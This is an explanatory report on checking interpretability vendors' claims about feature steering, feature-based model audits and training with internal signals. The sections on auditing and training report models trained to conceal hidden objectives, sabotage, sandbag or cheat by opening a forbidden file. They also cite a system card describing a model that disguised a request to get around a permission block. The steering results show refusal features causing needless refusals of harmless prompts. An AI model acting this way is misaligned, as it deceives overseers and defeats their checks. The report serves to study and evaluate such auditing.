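The adjusted score is 2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN), where TP is the number of posts correctly matched to the tag, FP the number wrongly matched and FN the number missed. The weight w depends on how common the tag is. With the researchers' settings, w is about 10 for a tag on 1% of posts, so a wrong match counts about ten times as much as a miss. This favours features that are active mainly on posts about the topic. It also makes some allowance for how people tag posts, since a question about applying for a PhD may mention Europe without having a "Europe" tag.

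They steered with each chosen feature, tuned its strength separately, and scored the answers by AxBench's method. On several forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, far above the original SAE result but below prompting. The gap between steering and prompting mostly closed on the concept rating alone, so the remaining difference must come mainly from fluency and following instructions.

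This is good evidence that some SAE features have the effects their new labels describe, and that AxBench's low score partly reflected bad labels. The choice of features also mattered. When Jørgensen and Hansen kept the original automatic labels, the features their method chose still steered better than randomly chosen ones.

The comparison with LoRA is also uneven, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts while the new SAE score comes from simple tags. Prompting did better with the simple tags, so LoRA might have too if the researchers had run it on them. The researchers also present tuning the strength for each feature as a change from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues describe doing the same for each concept, so this tuning probably explains little of the gain.

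A customer also can't assume that a feature for their own concept would work as well. The tested features were a small selection from a dictionary of about 131,000, and the method failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with a public SAE. Ember supported that model, but with Goodfire's own SAE. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as a form of "controlled damage" to the model, and they think this makes steering less useful in production than in research.

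The result suggests that vendors could improve their catalogues by separately listing the features that have passed a steering test, each with a label for its effect and a recommended strength. Customers would have fewer features to choose from but a much better chance of getting the labelled effect.

### An independent test of Auto Steer

Auto Steer might have had an advantage over the SAE method tested in AxBench, because it picked its features from examples and could combine several. *Mind the Coherence Gap* tested Auto Steer in January 2025 on the 8B and 70B Llama models that Ember supported. The test used ten goals, such as "be professional" and "be creative", with 30 prompts for each. An LLM judge rated coherence and behaviour from 1 to 5. The prompting baseline only added the goal to the end of the user's prompt.

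Auto Steer lowered coherence by about 0.6 points, while prompting left it unchanged. For most goals, prompting also produced the behaviour at least as well as Auto Steer. Using both together changed the behaviour most, but coherence still fell. In one of the worst cases, a model steered for creativity answered a request for a story about a magical forest with a string of words like "ideas ideas magical ideas forest ideas".

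On the larger model, an LLM that chose three features from a list of ten did better than Auto Steer on both ratings. This suggests that part of the problem was how Auto Steer selected features, which Goodfire could have improved.

The test was a one-week project that used arbitrary goals and a single small judge model, and Goodfire updated its software afterwards. The author calls the numbers directional. They would be weak evidence on their own, but they are consistent with Deng's later admission that steering with Goodfire's first API worked less well than prompting and fine-tuning.

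### Side effects on other topics

Five months after the bridge demo, Anthropic tested steering Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and political views (*Evaluating feature steering*, 2024). The researchers measured general knowledge with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and bias with BBQ, another question set.

The researchers steered 29 features at strengths from −20 to 20. The MMLU score changed little for any feature between −5 and 5, but dropped sharply outside this "sweet spot". Even within the sweet spot, steering had large side effects on other topics. Raising a feature labelled "Gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10%, perhaps because the model overemphasized gender. It also increased the age bias score by 13%, although the feature isn't particularly active on text about age.

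Steering with a feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, as expected. It also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while steering with a feature about immigration changed them by only 3.9%. A customer who checked only MMLU would not have seen these effects.

In the same study, steering with a feature labelled "Multiple perspectives and balance" reduced the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7% without lowering accuracy on BBQ. In a small preliminary comparison, prompts had side effects similar to those of steering, which supports Bissell's complaint about prompts. Anthropic concluded that feature steering "may not yet be a reliable way" to make targeted changes. The researchers tested only 29 of millions of features, and their method altered how the model processed the user's question, which may have added to the side effects.

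A later study of social bias, *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, found that steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned models, which are what most customers use. This difference was not visible in the overall scores, so a buyer should ask for results on each kind of output as well as the total.

### Steering a model to refuse

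Ember's jailbreak claim depends on a refusal feature. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested such features on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They looked at the features active while the model refused one dangerous request, then checked which of them increased refusals on a wider set. They held each of two especially promising features at a fixed high value on every prompt and compared the results with those of a system prompt, a standing instruction that advised the model to consider safety before answering.

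| Method | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K (school maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature 20528 | 79.1% | 19.5% | 57.5% | 76.9% |
| Feature 22373 at strength 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature 22373 at strength 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

Steering with feature 22373 at strength 12 made the model refuse almost all unsafe prompts, but also more than two thirds of harmless ones. The model's maths score fell by more than half, and its MMLU score fell to within 11 points of random guessing.

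Feature 20528 is fairer to compare with the system prompt because both led to nearly the same share of needless refusals. The feature stopped about ten percentage points more of the unsafe prompts, but it lowered the MMLU score by 11 points, while the system prompt lowered it by less than one. In a different test, where an attacker works towards a harmful request over several turns, the system prompt reduced the attacks' average success rate from 56% to 29%, and feature 22373 at strength 12 reduced it to 33%.

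O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the steered model's answers to the knowledge and maths tests, so refusals don't explain its lower scores. The model had become worse at the tests, and on MMLU it started to favour answer C. Steering with a feature for philosophy could do even more damage, so the problem isn't limited to safety features. Results on Llama 3.1 8B were similar. Refusals rose from 60% to 80% of unsafe prompts and from 3% to 12% of harmless ones, and the MMLU score fell by about nine points.

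Gentler steering worked much better against one kind of attack, which adds machine-optimised text to a harmful request. With both features at strength 4, the attack's success rate fell from 54% to 13%. The MMLU score dropped by only three points and the maths score rose slightly. However, the researchers had optimised the attack text against the unsteered model. An attacker with access to the steered model could optimise against it and might succeed more often.

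These 2024 experiments used small models and mostly one fairly small SAE, so their exact figures are weak evidence about a product sold today. They still show which measurements a seller should provide.

### Does conditional steering avoid the damage?

O'Brien and colleagues steered on every prompt in their main tests. Ember's version steered only when it detected a jailbreak, which should make a large difference. Suppose a detector catches 90% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and the software then applies feature 22373 at strength 12. With the rates in the table, the model would refuse

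- 0.9 × 96.0% + 0.1 × 58.3% = 92% of unsafe prompts
- 0.05 × 68.4% + 0.95 × 6.0% = 9% of harmless prompts.

If the detector also flagged 5% of MMLU questions, the score would fall from 68.8% to about 67.2%. With a false positive rate of 0.5%, the loss would be less than 0.2 points. This calculation assumes that the flagged prompts are typical, but the harmless prompts a detector flags tend to resemble harmful ones, and the steered model may refuse more of them.

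Goodfire's claim of no effect on performance could therefore be nearly true. The claims about latency and cost are also plausible, since checking a few features of a model that is already running takes little computation. But how well this works depends almost entirely on the detector, and the launch post doesn't give its error rates.

Once a detector has flagged a jailbreak, software can send a standard refusal instead of steering the model. In the same example, that software would refuse about 96% of unsafe prompts and 11% of harmless ones. Steering lets a few more harmless requests through and stops slightly fewer harmful ones, which isn't much of an advantage. It could be more useful for borderline prompts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest using it when a classifier is uncertain. The model could then still answer if the request turned out to be harmless.

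Some customers want the opposite edit, because their model refuses too many harmless requests. Goyal and Daumé use this edit as their case study and divide the checks for side effects into three kinds: whether the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities, whether related behaviour that should stay the same does so, and whether that behaviour survives when the inputs change. Here, the related behaviour is refusing harmful requests. An edited model could do well on MMLU and refuse plainly harmful requests, yet comply when someone disguises them. A seller of such an edit should therefore repeat the jailbreak tests on the edited model, even if the edit seems unrelated to safety.

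### The comparison a buyer should run

A buyer should start by measuring the effect of steering at several strengths, including zero. Suppose an insurer wants its chatbot to explain policies in plain language. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Setting | Plain-language answers | Fluent answers | Unrelated questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 40% | 99% | 80% |
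| Steering, strength 2 | 55% | 99% | 80% |
| Steering, strength 4 | 75% | 97% | 77% |
| Steering, strength 6 | 82% | 85% | 70% |
| Prompt | 78% | 99% | 80% |

A seller could truthfully advertise "up to 82% plain-language answers" and "no loss of accuracy", even though no single setting achieves both. The insurer should decide beforehand how much accuracy it can accept losing. If its limit is one percentage point, the insurer has to use strength 2, where steering does much worse than the prompt.

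Another useful check is to steer along a random direction that changes the activations by the same amount. If the random direction lowers accuracy just as much, the loss probably comes from disturbing the model at all, so choosing a different feature may not help. If the random direction also makes the answers plainer, the feature's label doesn't explain the effect.

Unrelated tasks should include some that matter to the business, such as calculating a premium, and some on topics close to the one being changed. Testers should ask the model the same questions with and without steering. If b answers change from right to wrong and c change from wrong to right, the loss of accuracy on n questions is (b − c)/n, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.96 × √(b + c)/n. If 90 of 2,000 answers get worse and 50 get better, the loss is 2 percentage points, give or take 1.2. A test with 100 questions would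 probably miss a loss of this size.

The prompt should get as much effort as the steering. If the vendor tries 14 steering strengths, someone should try about 14 versions of the prompt on the same practice questions. It's also worth testing steering and prompting together and, if the customer has enough examples, a fine-tuned model. People who don't know which method produced which answer should rate a sample, because LLM judges make mistakes. Jørgensen and Hansen found answers that clearly matched the intended topic but got a concept rating of 0 from the judge.

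Finally, the buyer should fix the feature, the strength and the prompt, then run everything once on a set of questions that nobody used to choose them. For the insurer, this set should include long conversations, angry customers and every language the chatbot supports. If the goal is to resist jailbreaks, the testers should write new attacks against the steered model, and the set should include harmless questions about sensitive subjects. Steering is perhaps most likely to beat a prompt in long conversations, because a model can drift away from an instruction from many turns earlier, while the software can apply the same edit at every turn.

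## Checking claims that an audit of features finds hidden faults

Vendors also sell help with finding a model's faults. Goodfire's "health check" is meant to find problems inside a model before they affect its performance. The company also says customers can see when a prediction depends on a spurious correlation, a pattern that happened to hold in the training data. In its safety statement, Goodfire listed auditing and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) among the most promising uses of its technology.

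Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, trained a model to favour lower doses in medical questions when the patient is Asian. An auditor who notices that the doses are lower for Asian patients has found this fault. Explaining it takes more work, such as deleting the patient's race from the same questions and checking whether the doses go back up. Showing that a model has no such faults is much harder, because the auditor has to know how often the audit misses them.

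### Auditing games

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's faults, so researchers plant a fault and see whether auditors can find it. In March 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a blind test of this kind. The model had a hidden objective of getting high ratings from reward models, the automated graders used in training, and its makers had trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the objective.

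This is good evidence that an audit can uncover a fault the model won't disclose, but weaker evidence that feature catalogues help. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams inspected active SAE features, but that SAEs were one of several techniques. In another, introduced by Marks and colleagues, the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Measuring what the features contributed would require running the same audit with and without them.

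An audit can also find hidden faults without using features. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel. It uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues compared results with and without each tool on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests and a habit of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

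The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It audited every model 16 times with each of 13 set-ups. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Extra tool | Average success |
|---|---|
| None, only ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Batches of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
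| Batches of conversations in which the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Batches of answers whose opening words the tool supplies | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without automatic batches | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools only send prompts to the model, and a second language model writes up to 100 varied prompts for each batch. The sparse autoencoder gave little benefit on any type of model. Goodfire had released it for this version of Llama, so this is close to a direct test of a vendor's feature catalogue.

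Other tools that read or alter a model's internals did better in some cases. One was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. The five internals tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. On the hardest group, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

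The test was somewhat unfair to the SAE. The agent received features from 50 fixed prompts and couldn't request them for its own conversations, as a human auditor would surely want to. Goodfire had also trained the SAE on the original Llama, before anyone planted the faults. A better agent with a more flexible tool might find more faults using the same features, but a vendor would have to demonstrate that improvement against the batch-questioning tools as well as ordinary chat.

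AuditBench also doesn't measure false accusations, because every model has a planted fault and the agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. False accusations can be a serious problem. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a game about models that deliberately underperform on tests, the auditors misjudged most of the models and raised false alarms about harmless ones.

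### Why the right evidence may not help

One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The SAE turned up a clearly relevant feature, labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". The agents responded with generic questions about puzzles and code and didn't work out that the model was cheating. Someone who already knows the fault can easily see the connection, but an auditor has to pick out that label from a long list and think of the right hypothesis.

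Sheshadri and colleagues call this problem the tool-to-agent gap. Agents may also fail to use a good tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. A tool can also distract an agent. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agents investigated those instead of continuing with more useful questions.

An audit that uses no features can also collect evidence of a fault and then fail to report it. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's own audit on three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts per audit. Its individual summaries almost always flagged the sabotage, but its overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. A human researcher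 who read the most suspicious transcripts classified all five models correctly within two hours. The result is weak evidence about models that hide their sabotage, because these saboteurs made no effort to hide. But it suggests that the summary score in a vendor's "health check" could miss a fault that the underlying evidence shows.

### A feature can show the topic and miss the cause

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools help an auditor predict a model's decisions. They trained 720 copies of a small Google model, each with its own hidden rule. For example, a model might approve a request only if oversight is low and the risk score is above 70. Each case listed ten facts, and the rule used one to four of them.

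Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation, and the rest learned no explanation. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's decisions on 90 other cases.

| What the agent saw besides ten decisions | No explanation trained | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
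| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| SAE features with labels | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

Relevance patching traces how much each fact in the input contributes to the model's choice between yes and no. It reads internals but doesn't need a feature catalogue. It was more useful than asking the model, except when the model had learned to tell the truth. An ordinary program that searched for rules consistent with the ten decisions, without any access to internals, scored between 76.3% and 78.5%, also better than the SAE. (The program did have the advantage of knowing what form the rules took.)

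To see why the SAE didn't help, Zhong and colleagues checked whether each tool's scores could separate the facts a rule used from those it ignored. The SAE did no better than chance (AUC about 0.50), while the tracing methods scored above 0.79. A feature for "risk score" may be active whenever the prompt contains a risk score, whether or not the model uses it. An auditor who reads the label learns only what the case is about, which is already clear from the prompt.

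They also prove a limit on how much any tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

An auditor trying to predict a model's decision on a new case may already have a set of example decisions and the model's explanation. If a tool's output adds no information about the decision beyond these and the case itself, it can't improve the best possible accuracy of the prediction. If it adds 0.005 nats (a unit of information), the best possible accuracy improves by at most √0.0025, or five percentage points. Real auditors fall short of the best possible accuracy, so a tool could still help them by pointing out something they had overlooked.

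### Planted faults and natural ones

A planted fault might be unrealistically easy to find, because training a model intensively on one odd behaviour can leave obvious traces in its activations. Szablewski and colleagues studied this with small models that had harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in military conversations. They planted each quirk with seven training methods and adjusted the training so the models showed it about equally often. Success at finding the quirk still varied widely between methods. A more realistic method, which mixed the quirk into the model's normal training data, often made it harder to find.

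The researchers then trained new models on the first models' answers. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 16.3% of attempts on these new models, compared with 41.1% on models with directly planted quirks. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results. The strongest results generally came from comparing a model with a version that lacked the quirk. A customer who has fine-tuned an open model has such a version, but the developer of a new model often has nothing suitable to compare it with.

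Planting a fault can also make it harder to find. Wang and colleagues found that some published test models had lost much of their general ability, and one repeated itself in ordinary conversation. Across 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, the logit lens, which translates activations directly into words, worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). They also found signs of damage in the Pando models. Scores on planted faults can therefore be misleadingly high or low, so a vendor should report results for several planting methods.

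A better test uses behaviour that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, had an agent look for unexpected behaviour in ordinary transcripts and then edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, a model made a coding mistake that seemed to come from misleading parameter names. The agent could test this by renaming the parameters and running the edited prompt 30 times to see whether the mistake still occurred.

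The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour. It did no better with an SAE, an activation oracle or a third tool that describes activations in words than by reading the transcript alone. The researchers had chosen these tools because each had helped in earlier games with planted faults. The tools' outputs usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never included a statement that one caused the other.

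This is strong evidence against assuming that success in an auditing game will carry over to everyday faults, especially since three of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which uses such tools itself. But most of the behaviours were simple, and the researchers think that more complex ones, such as writing code to fool a grader, may be easier to recognise in activations.

### Features in system cards

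A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's cards examine model internals partly to investigate whether a model recognises tests, since a model that does might behave well only during them. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes experiments that suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, then measured its behaviour in scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour. If the model behaves worse after this edit, its earlier good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test. This method gives better evidence about causes than observing when a feature activates, but it needs the same random-direction control as other kinds of steering.

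In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says only that it "experimented with" SAE features, activation oracles and attribution graphs (diagrams of how features influence one another). The model scored better than its predecessor on a measure of how often it said it was in a test. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic didn't consider this a clear improvement, because other analysis suggested that the model could often recognise tests without saying so.

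The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, which has a section on large-scale monitoring of activations during training, draws bolder conclusions. In one episode, a safeguard stopped an earlier version of the model from starting a process with elevated permissions. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then tried to get around it by disguising the request. Features associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion were active during such episodes. The card takes this as an indication that the model was aware its actions were deceptive, even where its written reasoning was ambiguous. Anthropic later wrote that interpretability analyses indicate Mythos 5 knows that some of its reckless actions are transgressive.

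These conclusions may be right, but they need a control, because a "concealment" feature might also be active when a model reads about a security rule and then obeys it. Anthropic could compare these episodes with similar ones in which the model was blocked and asked for permission. The features helped to explain misbehaviour that was already visible in the model's actions, so the example doesn't show that a search of features would have found it.

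Karvonen and colleagues point out that most case studies in system cards don't compare the tool's findings with what a reader could learn from the transcript. They advise treating causal claims based on these tools as only "suggestive evidence". For instance, a statement that a model considered its behaviour legitimate is reassuring only if the model would have behaved differently if it had thought otherwise.

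The system cards don't conclude that the models are free of hidden faults. Anthropic's overall estimate of alignment risk for Claude Opus 4.8, quoted in the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.8*, is "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". Another post, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, praises the card's honesty about its limits but argues that it states some verdicts with more confidence than the methods justify, partly because most of the evaluators come from the same family of models.

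### What an empty search is worth

Suppose a vendor searches a customer's model for features related to deception and finds none active. The value of this result depends on how often the same search finds deception that is there. If p is the chance of a fault before the audit and s is the share of such faults that the audit finds, then the chance that the model has the fault after an empty search is

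p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

Suppose the chance of a fault before the audit (p) is 10%, and the audit never reports a fault in a model that has none. If the audit detects 58% of faults (s), the average success rate of the best AuditBench tool, then finding nothing lowers the chance of a fault to 4.5%. At the 35.5% success rate for ordinary chat, the chance is still 6.7%. At a 95% detection rate, it falls to about 0.6%. A vendor that doesn't know its detection rate can't say which of these figures applies.

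An SAE search could miss many hidden faults for the same reasons that any catalogue search is unreliable, including missing concepts, misleading labels, absorption, splitting and features that the vendor has removed. It could also miss a fault that depends on the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

The choice of prompts matters just as much. A model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers may show no sign of this on 50 generic prompts. In AuditBench, none of the tools that inspect a model's internals helped the agent find this behaviour. Having the model write the user's messages exposed the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another, because the invented users kept saying they worked at Anthropic. An auditor who searches features only on generic prompts could miss any fault that needs a particular trigger.

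A search that finds nothing is more informative when it targets a specific fault and the vendor has tested the method on similar cases. For a medical model, the vendor could plant dosage biases of different strengths in several copies, mix in some unbiased copies, and report how many biased ones the search missed. A low miss rate would support a claim about dosage bias in that kind of model, but not a claim that the model is free of other faults.

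### Features as leads

The best argument for auditing internals is that they can suggest questions that nobody would otherwise have asked. One AuditBench model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. The auditing agent found this in one of 16 runs using ordinary chat. It succeeded in eight using Goodfire's SAE, because features about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two batch-questioning tools. The SAE wasn't necessary here, but it gave the agent a correct lead, which the agent could confirm by talking to the model.

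Some evidence comes from faults that nobody planted for a test. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) looks for suppressed knowledge in Chinese models. An SAE in the study had protest-related features that were active on a question about how people remember June 4, 1989, the date of the Tiananmen Square crackdown. But the question already pointed to the topic, and the researchers warn that an SAE might just be a way to search a dataset. An auditor who reads about a protest in the passages on a feature's page may learn what those passages contain rather than what the model knows. To reduce this risk, the researchers removed text containing sensitive keywords before generating the labels.

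Internals should be most useful when a model's own account is unreliable, as the results for relevance patching suggest. Karvonen and colleagues still consider their tools valuable because no other method provides the same evidence about internal states. A false lead takes some of an auditor's time, but finding a serious fault usually justifies it. To show that its features are worth that time, a vendor could give two teams the same model and budget but let only one team see the features. It could then count the faults each team finds and confirms by testing the model's behaviour.

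## Checking claims about training with internal signals

Steering and auditing both start from a model that has already been trained. Goodfire now also tries to control what a model learns during training, an approach it calls intentional design. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, McGrath gives the example of training a model on maths problems worked out in pirate speech. The model gets better at maths, but it also learns to talk like a pirate. Intentional design is meant to let a developer keep the improvement in maths without the pirate speech.

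Goodfire's first published demonstration is simpler and uses reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training favours those that earn a high score, called the reward. In this demonstration, a probe on a model's activations supplies part of the reward.

### One training step

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used this method to reduce hallucinations, meaning false factual claims, in Google's open model Gemma 3 12B. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and a second estimates how likely each is to be false. If the second probe flags a claim, the model has to choose whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and write a response. Two more probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, grade these responses. The reward is

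R = legibility × relevance × p

where p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the response dealt with the false claim properly. The original Gemma grades the other two by reading the text.

Suppose an answer gives the wrong birth year for a chemist, and the model writes four responses. All the scores are invented.

| Response | Legibility | Relevance | p | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
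| Gives the right year | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Withdraws the year | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Changes the birthplace instead | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Garbled text that the probe happens to like | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the first two responses more likely and the last two less likely. The model answers new questions, and the cycle repeats.

The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma while it processes each response. Training does not change that copy, so the model being trained can raise its reward only by writing different text.

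### "By half", 58% and 10%

In its Series B announcement, Goodfire said it had "reduced hallucinations in an LLM by half using interpretability-informed training". The web post accompanying Goodfire's paper *Features as Rewards* puts the reduction at 58% "when run with our probing harness". It also claims a cost per intervention about 90 times lower than an LLM judge's and "no degradation on standard benchmarks".

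The 58% comes from 999 test questions in the Longfact++ dataset, which call for long, detailed answers. The web post mentions eight subject areas, but the test questions cover only four: biography, medicine, law and citations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out every checkable claim, such as a name or a date, and searched the web for evidence. It labelled each claim as supported, not supported or lacking enough information, and the "not supported" claims counted as hallucinations. In the data used to build the probes, the original model made about 65 claims per answer, about 15 of them unsupported.

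Prasad and colleagues split the reduction into three parts. For every 100 false claims by the original model, the results were:

| System | False claims left |
|---|---|
| Original model | 100 |
| Trained model on its own | 90 |
| With corrections and retractions inserted as it writes | 55 |
| After subtracting the false claims that these resolve | 42 |

A customer who runs the trained model without the probes therefore gets a 10% reduction. The other 48 percentage points depend on running the probes alongside the model. In the best result, the system also wrote 32 candidate responses to each flagged claim and used the probes to help choose one.

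The largest part, 35 points, arises because a model that has just corrected itself makes fewer false claims in the rest of the answer. Goodfire reports that the untrained model gets 24.9 points of this effect when it corrects itself in the same way. With probes and inserted corrections, the untrained model's total reduction was about 31%, so about half of the advertised improvement was available without reinforcement learning. Goodfire's system substantially reduces hallucinations, but the company's investor announcement overstates how much the training contributed.

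"Resolved" also needs explaining. The probes caught 56% of the false claims that the trained model made during the test, and about 15% of the claims they flagged were false alarms. The model corrected 22% of the false claims they caught, retracted 36% and handled the other 42% badly, so it replaced only about 12% of all its false claims with the right fact. A retraction warns the reader, which is valuable in a medical answer, but it doesn't provide the right fact.

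Without inserted corrections, the trained model made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original, so it didn't reduce its errors by saying less. With inserted corrections it made 59.1, or about 7% fewer, which can explain only a small part of the reduction.

A bigger weakness is that Gemini both provided the labels for the probes and graded the final result, using the same prompts and tools. If Gemini wrongly accepts a certain kind of claim, the probes may learn to accept it too, and the test will record an improvement. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand, which helps. A buyer could ask to have people or a different model grade a few hundred claims from before and after training.

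### The cost and benchmark claims

The 90-fold saving comes from Prasad and colleagues, who estimate that using Gemini with web search to grade the first 300 training steps would have cost $344,064, while the probes cost $3,818. But the $3,818 seems to cover only the computing used for rewards. To build the probes, the group first had Gemini check nearly five million claims twice and grade more than half a million corrections. A company that reuses the probes can spread that cost over many training runs, but one that trains a single model should include all of it when calculating the saving.

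Gemma itself would cost less to run as a judge than Gemini. When choosing the best of 256 responses, the probes did nearly 15 percentage points better than Gemma's own written grades. This result favours Goodfire, since both methods use the same model. However, as in the Rakuten comparison, only the probes had learned from labelled examples.

Nine of the ten benchmark scores changed by one point or less. The tenth, MMLU, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. If Goodfire used the full test of about 14,000 questions, a drop this large would rarely happen by chance. The drop may be acceptable in exchange for fewer false claims, but it's wrong to call it "no degradation", especially as MMLU measures factual knowledge.

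Goodfire's set-up gave the original Gemma 23.3% on the maths test MATH, while Google reports 83.8%. Differences in prompting or scoring may explain the gap, but a test that captures so little of a model's ability could easily miss a decline in it. The benchmarks also appear to test the trained model without the inserted corrections. Prasad and colleagues found that repeated or severe corrections occasionally made an answer degenerate, and a benchmark of the model alone wouldn't detect that.

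### The forbidden file

Goodfire's researchers applied internal signals to the problem of cheating in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026). They trained Qwen3.5-9B on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave only a range that contained the target. The exact number was in a file the model was instructed not to open.

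A correct answer earned a reward r of 0.8 + 0.2/n, where n is the number of tries. The researchers subtracted a penalty:

r′ = r − λs

Here s is how strongly the model's activations pointed in a "cheating" direction, compared with other attempts at the same puzzle, and λ sets the strength of the penalty, at most 0.4. Suppose λ is 0.4 and a model opens the file and solves the puzzle on its first try, with s = 1.5. Its reward falls from 1 to 0.4. The reward for an honest attempt that takes two tries, with s = −0.5, rises from 0.9 to 1.1, so the honest attempt now earns more.

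The group then gave the models chess puzzles with a forbidden file that contained the best move. None of the models had trained on chess.

| Model | Opened the file, Countdown | Opened the file, chess | Solved chess honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | about 15% | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 100% | 99% | 1% |
| Penalty based on the model's own activations | near 0% | at most 0.4% | 48–60% |
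| Penalty based on a separate frozen model | near 0% | at most 0.4% | 71% |

Booth accurately reports the chess result as 99% against less than 1%, but the 99% comes from a model that ordinary training had taught to cheat. The drop from 30% in the untrained model better measures how much the penalty improved the model's behaviour, and it is still large. A penalty based on a random direction didn't work, so the content of the signal matters. One version of the cheating direction came from synthetic programming examples unrelated to Countdown, which is good evidence that the direction captures something general.

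The obvious baseline is a rule that subtracts points whenever the model opens the file. Fel and colleagues don't list this penalty among their baselines, though they could have used it, since they already counted how often the model opened the file. Their closest comparison discarded the attempts in which the model opened the file, and this prevented cheating in only one of three runs. If a direct penalty worked as well as the probe in both games, a customer with this problem wouldn't need a probe. Internal signals would be more valuable against forms of cheating that nobody can describe in a rule beforehand.

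The puzzles had a second shortcut. The target was always the lowest number in the range, so a model that learned this could earn full reward without opening the file. The honest solve rates of 96–98% on Countdown therefore show that the models obeyed the instruction, but may overstate how well the models learned to solve the puzzle as intended.

### Sycophancy and chest X-rays

The sycophancy test used a different kind of training and a different penalty. Fel and colleagues trained OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on pairs of better and worse answers. Less than 1% of the examples looked sycophantic to an LLM judge, yet this training is known to make the model more sycophantic. The researchers therefore penalised its reliance on a sycophancy direction:

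penalty = λ(ga)²

Here a is how strongly the activations point in that direction, and g is how much the model's preference for the better answer changes when the activations move slightly along it. If the preference doesn't depend on the direction, g is zero and there is no penalty, even if the model detects sycophancy.

The researchers measured sycophancy by having the model answer factual multiple-choice questions, telling it that it was wrong, and counting how often it changed its answer. With the penalty, sycophancy stayed near its level before this stage of training, and the model kept nearly all the benefits of the training. The method also worked on models with 13 billion and 32 billion parameters. However, subtracting an internal score from the reward, as in Countdown, did no better here than training less, so a vendor needs separate evidence for each method. A model that never changes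 its answer would also get a perfect score on this test, so a buyer should check that the model still accepts valid corrections.

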